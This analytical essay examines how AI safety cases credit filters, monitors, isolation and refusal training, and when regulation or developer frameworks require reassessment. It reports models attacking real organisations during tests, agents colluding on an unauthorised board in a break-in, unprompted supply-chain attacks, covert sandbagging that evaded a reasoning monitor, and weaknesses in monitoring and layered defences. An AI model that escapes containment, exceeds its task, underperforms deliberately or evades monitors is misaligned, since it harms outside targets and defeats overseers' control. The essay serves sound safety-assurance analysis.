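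The largest difference is that AI mitigations face attackers who adapt. If a filter misses one attack in ten and the attempts are independent, someone who makes ten attempts has about a 65 per cent chance of getting through at least once. But an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse and share it, so the filter fails against that wording almost every time until the developer notices. The average failure rate in last month's tests may therefore be a poor guide to next month's. A flood can also disable several defences at once, but attackers can deliberately search for a way to do so.

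The model itself may also interfere with the assessment. Stelling and colleagues note that advanced systems might hide dangerous capabilities during tests or work around the restrictions placed on them. Nuclear inspectors have to worry about pumps that nobody tests under full load, but a pump cannot recognise a test and change its behaviour in response.

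## Which deployment-time mitigations can an AI safety case count?

An AI safety case can count a filter, monitor or similar measure if the developer shows that it is running in the product people use, withstands determined attempts to bypass it, and will keep working. No regulator has set detailed conditions like these for AI, so they have to come from older industries and from the few AI safety cases that researchers have written and criticised in public.

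### When a safety case needs credit

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of safety case that Google DeepMind could make against misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model is not capable enough to help anyone do the harm. In a control case, the model is capable enough, but the developer argues that mitigations keep people from using the capability.

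Only the control case needs to count deployment-time mitigations. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues is an inability case, in which a monitor runs but the main conclusion does not depend on it.

An inability case is the stronger of the two while it holds, because it does not depend on safeguards that someone could defeat. But it may soon stop holding as models improve. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Less than 18 months later, it placed Astra in its highest category for cybersecurity.

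A developer can also try to keep a model from gaining dangerous capabilities. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) mentions changing how a model is trained to limit what it can do with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If leaving dangerous material out of the training data works, the model will do badly in a test even with every safeguard off, and the developer can make an inability case. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, usually leaves the model with the knowledge, so a developer that relies on refusals is making a control case.

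### Tests with mitigations off and on

A developer has to test the model with its mitigations off to find out which case it can make. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) define this version of the model as one that refuses nothing. They argue that developers should also test the model with mitigations on and report both results, because either is easy to misread alone.

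| Mitigations off | Mitigations on | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability | Reliably refuses | Probably safe, even if the developer releases the model openly |
| No dangerous capability | Often complies | Possibly safe now, but a more capable successor will need better mitigations |
| Dangerous capability | Reliably refuses | Possibly safe as a restricted online service, but not for open release |
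| Dangerous capability | Often complies | Not ready for any kind of release |

A developer in the third row needs credit for its mitigations. Suppose its model gives useful answers to 80 per cent of a set of dangerous questions with mitigations off and 2 per cent with them on. The developer is claiming credit for roughly that 78-point reduction.

An outside tester who sees only the 2 per cent may conclude that the model lacks the knowledge. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described some models in its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", although they still refused some requests. A low score from such a model cannot support an inability case, because nobody can tell how much of it comes from refusals. They also found that independent testers mostly examined models with mitigations on, possibly because developers gave them no other access. Their survey is from March 2025, and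 some developers have since started to report more.

Neither test is conclusive. With mitigations off, testers may fail to elicit all of the model's capabilities, and OpenAI's current framework also recognizes that a model may deliberately underperform. With mitigations on, a good result shows only that the attacks the testers tried did not work, so Bowen and colleagues call such a result a lower bound on the harm an adversary could cause.

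OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made this pair of tests a rule. The company would run the same evaluations on a model with and without its mitigations, and score each version as low, medium, high or critical. It could deploy the model only if the score with mitigations was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. OpenAI could therefore deploy a model that scored high without mitigations if the mitigations lowered its score to medium. OpenAI (2025) still described the rule as current in February 2025, two months before version 2 replaced the scores with a requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

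The 2023 framework tied OpenAI's security measures to the model's score without mitigations, since a thief could copy the model without its filters. A filter could therefore count when OpenAI decided whether to deploy the model but not when it decided how well to guard it, which seems right.

### What a test of Astra without its filters can show

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. The tests were run with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, its filters against dangerous hacking requests, switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people install, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). Nobody had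 asked either model for such an attack, and the targets were outside the assigned task. The environment was simulated, so the attacks harmed nobody.

This is strong evidence that Astra can carry out such an attack, at least in simulated conditions like these, so a safety case that covers this risk has to rely on something other than inability. The result is also relevant to anyone who gets Astra without the classifiers, such as a tester or a specially approved customer.

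The simulation left out the classifiers that ordinary customers get with the model, so it does not show how often the released product would attack or which product is safer. Astra attacked more often than Sol in the simulation, but if the classifiers stopped 90 per cent of Astra's attacks and 50 per cent of Sol's, 2.9 per cent of Astra's runs and 3.2 per cent of Sol's would end in an attack. The 90 and 50 per cent figures are invented, and the real ones will be unknown until someone runs the same simulation with the classifiers on.

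It is also uncertain how much the classifiers would help here, because they are mainly meant to stop users who ask for something dangerous, and in this test the model started the attack itself. A classifier that checks only requests might miss the attack, but one that also checks what the model is about to do would have a better chance of catching it.

Even the ranking of the models may depend on the test. A post by the software security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, describes another simulation in which reviewers flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra 34 times in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 times for Sol. Socket concludes that Astra behaved better in those settings, but that this does not show that it will stay within its instructions everywhere.

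### Five conditions for credit

When a developer does need credit for a mitigation, there are good reasons to ask for five things.

- It is present in the deployed configuration, meaning the exact combination of model, software and settings that users get.
- People with skill, time and an incentive have tried to get past it, and the developer has measured how hard that was.
- It does not fail for the same reasons as the other layers that the case counts, or the developer has measured how often they fail together.
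- Someone is watching for signs that it has stopped working and has the authority to act on them.
- The user cannot remove it.

A mitigation gets no credit if the deployed product does not run it or the user can remove it, even if it blocked everything in laboratory tests. The other conditions mostly affect how much credit a mitigation gets. A developer who has run only a small test, or whose two filters overlap, can still claim some credit, just as a nuclear analyst can count a pump with a high failure rate.

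Leaving a useful measure out of a safety case overstates the risk, as critics of strict nuclear analyses argue and an AI developer might too. But the developer can still run a filter without counting it, and can count it later when it has the evidence. If it counts the filter too early, it may already have released a dangerous model by the time it discovers the mistake.

### Isolation that was not there

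Two leading developers failed to meet the presence condition, seemingly the easiest, while testing their models' hacking abilities in 2026. Such a test is safe only if the model cannot reach real targets, so isolation is a credited mitigation even if nobody has written a safety case.

OpenAI's failure led to the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A risk estimate that treated the agents as 1,200 separate systems, each with its own small chance of trouble, would have been badly wrong.

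At the end of the same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during evaluations that it had misconfigured. The incidents went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The gap of about three months suggests that any routine checks on the evaluations' isolation missed the fault.

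A similar incident at the UK AI Security Institute had a different cause. Between 25 and 28 July, its staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times on several models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The testers had deliberately switched off the developers' classifiers for both models, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* explains.

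The institute had also deliberately given the agents internet access. Willison, who writes a blog about software and AI, called the lack of network isolation the most surprising part, and thought that with the classifiers off as well, the attacks were "entirely unsurprising". The institute had removed both mitigations and was relying on the models to stay within the task rather than on isolation to contain them. In 8 per cent of runs, the models did not stay within the task.

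Trying to reach a harmless outside server from inside the test environment before each run would be a more useful check than a diagram of the intended setup, which would not have revealed the problem at OpenAI or Anthropic. Nuclear plants test their emergency generators at intervals for much the same reason.

### An inability case that relied on oversight

A developer can also credit a mitigation without meaning to. In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability case arguing that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its developer did not intend. They reasoned that a scheming model would need both basic situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and of its surroundings) and the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did too poorly in tests to have both.

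*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a review by six outsiders, who spent about a day a week on the case for three months. Under their method, Assurance 2.0, a safety case is incomplete while it has unresolved "defeaters", doubts that could overturn the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then checked its scope and logic, modelled the system, identified ways severe harm might happen, weighed the test evidence, and wrote three counter-cases arguing that the original was inadequate.

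The reviewers could not tell which system the safety case covered. Google DeepMind had not specified whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also included the software that lets it act as an agent, its long-term memory, its tools and its guardrails. The reviewers drew their own diagram with eleven components, including access controls, safety monitors and the people who review the model's work. By their account, Google DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model.

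An unclear boundary can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is. A safety case that includes guardrails within the boundary needs separate evidence for them, while one that leaves them out may understate the system's protection. Leaving out tools and memory can instead understate the risk, because a model that seems unaware of its surroundings in a short test may get a good deal of information about them from documents and earlier sessions.

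Human oversight caused a related problem. Phuong and colleagues reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human employees from doing severe harm, so an AI under comparable oversight would need top human stealth to do the same. Without effective oversight, a less stealthy model might also cause such harm. The conclusion therefore depends on a mitigation, even though the argument looks like a pure inability case. Barrett and colleagues noticed this confusion between inability and control in their first reading. They also found that Google DeepMind had not adequately described the oversight, and that AI systems can act too fast and produce too much output for human reviewers to realistically check.

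The reviewers cite two accidents that required no stealth to challenge the claim about human employees. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million Windows computers. The CrowdStrike example is good evidence that one bad change can get past ordinary controls, although it involved no scheming. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the reviewers define severe harm as at least $1 billion in losses or more than 100 deaths, and the firm lost less than half that dollar amount.

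The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not match the stealth of the best humans on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it could not do so in real use. They had little contact with Google DeepMind and were not sure whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. They applied the standard for a deployment decision, so they may have held a research paper to a standard it was not written to meet, but the missing boundary would be a defect either way.

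### Layers that fail together

Developers usually put several mitigations around a model, and it is tempting to multiply their failure rates. Suppose that refusals stop 90 per cent of harmful attempts and a separate filter stops 95 per cent. If the two are independent, the filter also stops 95 per cent of what gets past the refusals, and very little is left:

10% × 5% = 0.5% of attempts succeed.

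Chemical engineers give full credit to a second layer only if it does not depend on the first, and here there is reason for doubt. The developer may have trained the model and the filter on similar examples, and a request that disguises its purpose well enough to fool one may fool the other. Suppose the filter stops only 60 per cent of what gets past the refusals:

10% × 40% = 4% of attempts succeed.

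If the model refuses 900 of 1,000 attempts and the filter stops 60 of the remaining 100, 40 get through. That is eight times the 5 that would get through if the filter stopped 95 per cent of the remainder. The filter could still score 95 per cent when tested alone on all 1,000 attempts, if it would also have stopped 890 of the 900 that the model refused. Nearly all its successes would then be against attempts that the model refuses anyway.

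Judging from the separate scores alone, the share of attempts that succeed could therefore be anywhere from zero to 5 per cent. The filter misses 50 attempts in 1,000, and the model might refuse all of those or none. An assessor who has only the two separate scores should assume 5 per cent, which means crediting the filter and ignoring the refusals.

The developer can earn more credit by testing the refusals and the filter together. In this test, the developer runs the attempts with the filter off, keeps the ones that get past the refusals, and measures how many of those the filter stops. The attackers in the test should know that both layers exist, since real attackers would look for an approach that works against both.

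### A worked safety case for misuse

The percentage of attempts blocked is an awkward measure, because a persistent attacker can make more attempts. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) instead measure how long an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. Their hypothetical developer has an assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm, so the developer cannot argue that the assistant lacks this ability. The developer uses refusal training, filters on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and daily updates to fix them.

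Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Then a paid red team, people who attack a system to test it, tries to get useful answers to those requests. The developer records how much time each member spends evading the safeguards and how many requests they fulfil.

The developer tests account bans separately, because a red team that kept losing its accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. A different team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. In the main test nobody loses an account, but each time the system would have banned someone, the developer adds that much time to the person's total.

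The next step converts time into risk. For each situation, the expected yearly harm is the number of attempts times the average chance that an attempt succeeds times the damage from a success. The safeguards make each attempt take longer, without changing the assistant's knowledge, and fewer people are willing to spend that long. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 novices a year begin an attempt, and that one in ten of those who keep going for long enough succeeds.

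- Without any assistant, an attempt takes 180 days. One person persists, which gives 0.1 successes a year.
- With an assistant that has no safeguards, it takes 30 days. Ten people persist, and there is one success a year.
- With safeguards that add 60 days, it takes 90 days. Two people persist, which gives 0.2 successes a year.

The assistant with safeguards adds 0.1 successes a year to the risk that existed anyway. The developer multiplies this by the damage per success and compares the result with its limit. If the red team was unskilled and evading the safeguards really adds only 20 days, an attempt takes 50 days. If five people persist that long, there are 0.5 successes a year in total. The assistant adds 0.4 of these, four times what the developer calculated. The case therefore requires the red team to be more competent, on average, than the novices it stands in for, and to have strong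 financial incentives to succeed.

Clymer and colleagues also meet the condition on monitoring. Their developer keeps the red team working after release and lets it search for weaknesses that other people have found. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To test whether a month is soon enough, they simulated all the safeguards suddenly failing. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attempts at this kind of harm are slow.

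The month would be too long for a harm that takes a few days, and they leave fast harms as an open problem. They also define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so the safeguards don't count as protection against a government or a well-funded group. They call the risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. Cautious inputs would help, but they warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

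One step looks weaker than they suggest. The tested safeguards can differ from the deployed ones as long as they are no stronger. In the example, the developer fixes weaknesses in the real product every 24 hours, but during the test it fixes them every 24 hours or after every three successful requests, whichever comes first. This could make the tested version harder to beat. They call the change conservative because experts judge that a novice would gain nothing from more than three answers a day. If the experts are wrong, the test could overstate the protection.

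The claim that the safeguards will stay in place also has little support. It rests on the developer's policies and on the judgement that nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. A change in company policy would be enough to undermine the claim.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance, criticize AI safety cases more broadly. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it passed its tests. AI researchers tend to take a finished model and argue from its behavior. The misuse case partly avoids this criticism because it includes plans for what happens after release. It does much less to address whether the developer should have trained the model differently.

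### Applying the conditions

Some common mitigations meet the five conditions much better than others. Refusal training appears twice because releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) changes nearly every answer.

| Mitigation | Present in the product? | What should a test measure? | Independent of other layers? | Can the developer see it fail? | Can users remove it? |
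|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Depends on the product and customer | Effort needed to get past it | Doubtful if it resembles the model's refusals | Partly, from logs and reported weaknesses | Not on the developer's servers |
| Monitoring and bans | Only where the developer keeps logs and acts on them | Time from misuse to response | Doubtful if it looks for the same signs as the filter | Partly, since missed misuse leaves no alert | No, but they may open new accounts |
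| Restricted access | Yes, if the developer enforces it everywhere | Effort needed for the wrong person to get in | Largely | Yes, if it audits accounts | No, but they may share accounts |
| Refusal training, online service | Yes, in the model itself | Effort needed to get past it | Doubtful if the filter had similar training | Partly, from logs | Sometimes, if they can retrain the model |
| Refusal training, open weights | Only in the original copy | Cost of removing it | Often the only layer left | No | Yes |

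A filter deserves the most credit when the developer runs the service itself and the customer has no exemption. If the same model is also available through a partner's platform or to trusted users with looser settings, the developer has to show separately that the filter is running in those cases.

Monitoring that only records misuse does not prevent it, so a safety case can credit only what the developer does in response. In the earlier example, where 4 per cent of attempts get past both layers, a person who can make 50 unrelated attempts has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. If the developer closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to 18 per cent. This assumes that the person cannot easily open another account and that one success is not enough to do the harm.

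Restricting who can use a model is a reasonable defence against criminals, provided the developer checks who its customers are. OpenAI's 2023 framework named restricted access as a potentially effective way to lower a model's score. But a model can act outside its instructions even when its user is not malicious. The UK AI Security Institute is about as trustworthy as a customer can be, and its agents still targeted real people. A safety case should credit restricted access against deliberate misuse and rely on other mitigations for the model's own misbehaviour.

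Refusal training has the advantage of being in every copy of the model. But some developers let customers retrain a model on their own data, and Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers bypassed the checks on these services and restored unsafe behaviour. A developer that offers retraining should retrain the model as an attacker would, then test it again, before counting refusals in its safety case.

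A developer that openly releases a model's weights can credit almost no deployment-time mitigations. Anyone can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or account checks, and can train away its refusals. The developer also cannot fix or recall downloaded copies. Clymer and colleagues mention one possible argument for releasing a dangerous model anyway, which is that open models might strengthen society's defences enough to outweigh the harm, for example by finding and repairing flaws in important software. A developer that made this argument would be asking for credit for work that other people have yet to do. Without that argument, the developer needs an inability case, based on tests of the model with every removable safeguard removed.

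## When does a change to AI mitigations require a new assessment?

For most changes to a frontier model's filters, monitors or access rules, the developer decides whether a new assessment is needed. The EU AI Act requires one after certain changes, but mainly for a different class of product. American state laws require a new public report in some cases, but they do not require a new approval.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

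Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that has been through a conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, needs another after a "substantial modification", even if the same customer goes on using it. Article 3(23) sets two conditions for a change to a system already on the market or in use to be substantial. First, the provider (the company that supplies the system) did not foresee or plan the change in the original assessment. Second, the change affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

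High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The requirements apply to the whole system and cover human oversight, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity, so a change can be substantial even if the model stays the same. Suppose a recruitment tool scores applicants and sends every score with less than 70 per cent confidence to a human recruiter. If the provider removes this filter, nobody checks the doubtful scores, and the tool probably needs a new assessment. A new access rule that let untrained staff check these scores might also require one, because it would weaken human oversight.

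The answer is less clear if the provider makes the filter stricter. Article 3(23) refers to changes that affect compliance, not only those that make it worse. Read literally, it could cover an improvement, much as the nuclear rule can require approval for a more accurate calculation. But a provider could reasonably argue that the change does not affect compliance if the system still meets every requirement, by a wider margin than before.

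A provider can avoid a new assessment by planning ahead, because the definition excludes changes that the provider planned in the first assessment. Article 43(4) also specifically exempts changes to systems that continue to learn while in use, as long as the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This is the EU's counterpart to the predetermined change control plans for American medical devices. If the provider of the recruitment tool showed at the start that the tool meets the requirements with the filter set anywhere between 60 and 80 per cent, it could later move the setting from 70 to 65 without a new assessment, but removing the filter would require one.

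The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models. Article 43(4) and the other high-risk rules apply only when a frontier model becomes part of a high-risk system. A company that builds its recruitment tool on a frontier model therefore has to watch for changes made by the model's developer. If the developer loosens a filter, the tool may behave differently even though the company has changed nothing.

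### When a Model Report needs an update

For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU Code of Practice requires a developer that signs it to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the model's risks. Examples include further training, access to new tools, a material change in how people use the model, and a serious incident. A developer that makes such a change deliberately has to finish the update before releasing the change. Signatories also have to send the EU's AI Office an update on their own most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

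A new filter or access rule can require an update even if the model is unchanged. This depends on whether the developer's justification relied on the old one. If a Model Report argues that a model is safe because only vetted laboratories can ask it about viruses, that argument no longer holds once everyone has that access. Making the filter stricter would normally not undermine the argument.

This duty is narrower than the duty to repeat a conformity assessment. The developer reassesses the risk and sends the result to the AI Office, but the Code does not require the office's approval before release.

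### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A large developer must include a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so each sets its own threshold.

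On a natural reading, changing a filter that runs separately from the model does not modify the model, because the filter is not part of it. A developer could set a broader test in its framework, but would then have to follow it. Removing a filter might also break a promise elsewhere in the framework, and California can fine the developer for breaking it. If the developer rewrites the promise first, it must publish the new version and justify any material change within 30 days.

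New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, required developers to review their safety protocols every year and take account of changes in their models' capabilities. It had no trigger equivalent to SB 53's. Later amendments brought the act much closer to SB 53, and it now appears to use the same trigger, which would leave the same doubt about filters.

The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI uses for SB 53 and the EU AI Act applies to covered models the company has released. It also applies to some models used internally, but only for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

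### What developers treat as a trigger

Early safety frameworks mostly tied reassessment to the growth of the model. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled. Removing a filter requires no training, so it would not have triggered those tests. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the three policies it compared typically called for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment.

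Version 2 of OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. Such a report lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the measures against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. A significant change in deployment conditions, such as releasing the model's weights or adding a major feature, can require a new report if the old one no longer reasonably applies. OpenAI will also review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. In doubtful cases, its internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

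OpenAI used this approach for "dots", always-on agents launched in late September 2026. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, the same model OpenAI had released earlier that month, but each has its own cloud computer and browser and can work unprompted for long periods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new tests, a separate Safeguards Report and a second decision by the company's leadership. In one test, a dot had to work out how far its permission extended as the user moved from one task to another. When testers raised the number of tasks in between from five to ten, the share of runs with moderate violations rose from 8.6 to 19.7 per cent, an increase that the tests of Astra as an ordinary coding assistant would not have shown.

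Google DeepMind's framework is less definite. Under it, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", but it doesn't specify what would make an update necessary or whether the company would then have to make one. Stelling and colleagues criticised similar wording in other frameworks. An outsider could not use Google DeepMind's published sentence to show that an update was overdue, though the company may have good internal rules for deciding when to update.

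| Rule | What prompts a new assessment or report? | Does a weaker filter count if the model is unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 43(4) | An unplanned change to a high-risk system that affects its compliance or purpose | Yes, if the system needs the filter to meet a requirement |
| EU Code of Practice | Grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds | Yes, if that case depends on the filter |
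| SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Probably not, unless the developer's framework includes it |
| RAISE Act | Apparently the same as SB 53 | Probably the same as SB 53 |
| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | Among other things, a significant change in deployment conditions | Yes, if the existing Safeguards Report no longer applies |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Not specified | Unclear |

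### How OpenAI reassessed Astra

Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, if a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. The framework listed security controls and gave examples of other safeguards for the High level, one step below, but specified none for Critical. OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level.

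On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It paused only the work on the model that did not yet meet a new set of controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for what it does. Some Astra training and evaluations already met the new controls and went ahead, but many others remained on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was rewriting its framework.

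OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In the same post it announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and two days later it released the model. The main additions were:

- *Refusals.* OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.
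- *Risky accounts.* For users whom OpenAI considers higher-risk, Astra refuses more requests, and monitors look at more than one conversation at a time.
- *Misalignment monitoring.* Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, and can stop the task.
- *Access.* A small group of testers got the advanced hacking capabilities first. Vetted defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.
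- *Internal controls.* OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated its training systems more strictly and required Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them.

The framework had mentioned most of these kinds of measures as examples for the High level but had not specified how strong any of them should be at the Critical level. OpenAI therefore chose most of the safeguards for its first Critical model while preparing to release it.

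Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how the rule is read. Being unable to rule out a capability is different from finding it, and the framework does not require OpenAI to publish its Critical standard before resuming work. *Path to Astra* also sets two goals for the safeguards, which are to prevent people from using Astra to attack well-protected systems and to quickly detect and contain seriously harmful actions that the model takes on its own. But the framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. Two goals in a blog post are also much less specific than the list of security controls for High. Halting until a new version of the framework was ready would have been closer to the plain meaning of the rule.

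### Who reviewed the safeguards

OpenAI's staff wrote a Safeguards Report, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Under the framework, leaders can decide without the group, but the board can reverse their decisions.

Outside organisations tested parts of the system. Four private companies looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. They could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, which made this a harder test of the safeguards than ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute examined how easy Astra is to monitor, but it had limited time, could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent, and made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability. These organisations supplied evidence, but the release did not need their approval.

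The new monitor also has gaps, which OpenAI describes in the system card. It runs while the model works, so harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. For certain requests from software developers, it can send alerts but cannot automatically pause the requests. A safety case could give the monitor full credit only where it can stop the model.

### OpenAI's reasons and the objections

OpenAI argued that defenders should be able to use models like Astra to find and fix security flaws before attackers exploit them. It also argued that Astra behaves better than its predecessor. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and a tempting way to cheat by breaking into the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also concluded from retrospective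 tests that the safeguards its released products had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

The cheating test result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after a well-known failure and may have trained Astra against similar behaviour. Six days after the release, it expanded the system card to explain how the test related to training, and cautioned that finding no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

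A more serious objection is that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, as OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026). The company instructed both models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the models' written reasoning caught Sol nearly every time and Astra less than 11 per cent of the time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra covertly underperforming on purpose.

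Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitor. Monitors that also saw the model's actions did much better in several other tests. When OpenAI instructed Astra to break in during the cheating test, a monitor that saw its actions caught every successful attempt. But the earlier results matter for credit even if Astra never tries to hide anything. A developer that applied the miss rate it had measured with Sol to Astra would overstate the monitor's protection, so replacing the model can be a reason to reassess a mitigation that has not changed.

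Users had a different complaint, that the safeguards also interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could slow, pause or stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI accepted more disruption at launch than it ultimately wants. It plans to reduce that disruption, which means loosening some of the mitigations on which it based the release. The company will then have to decide whether each change needs a new Safeguards Report.

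OpenAI also wrote the definition of Critical, ran most of the tests and judged its own safeguards. There is some evidence that its reviews can still stop a release. Later in September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been more deceptive in tests and more willing to exceed its instructions. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the decision in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, but noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had presented it as normal business, since users would not have liked the model. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with an unsafe model that customers wanted.

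### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

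The proposal moves the assessment earlier. A model in training can already do harm if it escapes its test environment, as the Hugging Face incident showed. It may also become more capable during a run, so an argument that was sound when training began may no longer hold a month later.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), describes how the process would work. The documentation would cover alignment training, model isolation and real-time monitoring. A member of another team would then look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report with an independent view of the risk, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would review the result, and any of them could veto the run. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time.

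OpenAI would also need a plan for pausing every affected run if it discovered something that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. A rule about changes would miss such discoveries, because the developer may have altered nothing. Nuclear plants have a similar rule: a supervisor who learns something that undermines an earlier decision should declare the equipment inoperable.

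The individual vetoes are stricter than the 2025 framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Mowshowitz was unsure whether the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it. By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

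### Screening five changes

A developer could adapt nuclear change screening to decide which changes need a new assessment. The following version is the author's illustration, and no regulator or developer has adopted it. It reduces the eight nuclear criteria to four questions:

1. Does the change affect anything that the safety case counts or assumes? If not, the developer may go ahead.
2. Could it make a harm more than minimally more likely or more severe?
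3. Could it make possible a kind of failure that the safety case does not consider?
4. Does it give a mitigation more credit, or change the method of measuring it?

If the answer to question 2 or 3 is yes, the developer has to reassess the affected parts of the safety case before making the change. If the answer is yes only for question 4, the developer may make the change but may not rely on the new result until it has completed the assessment. As in the nuclear rule, a yes answer still counts even if the change brings a benefit elsewhere.

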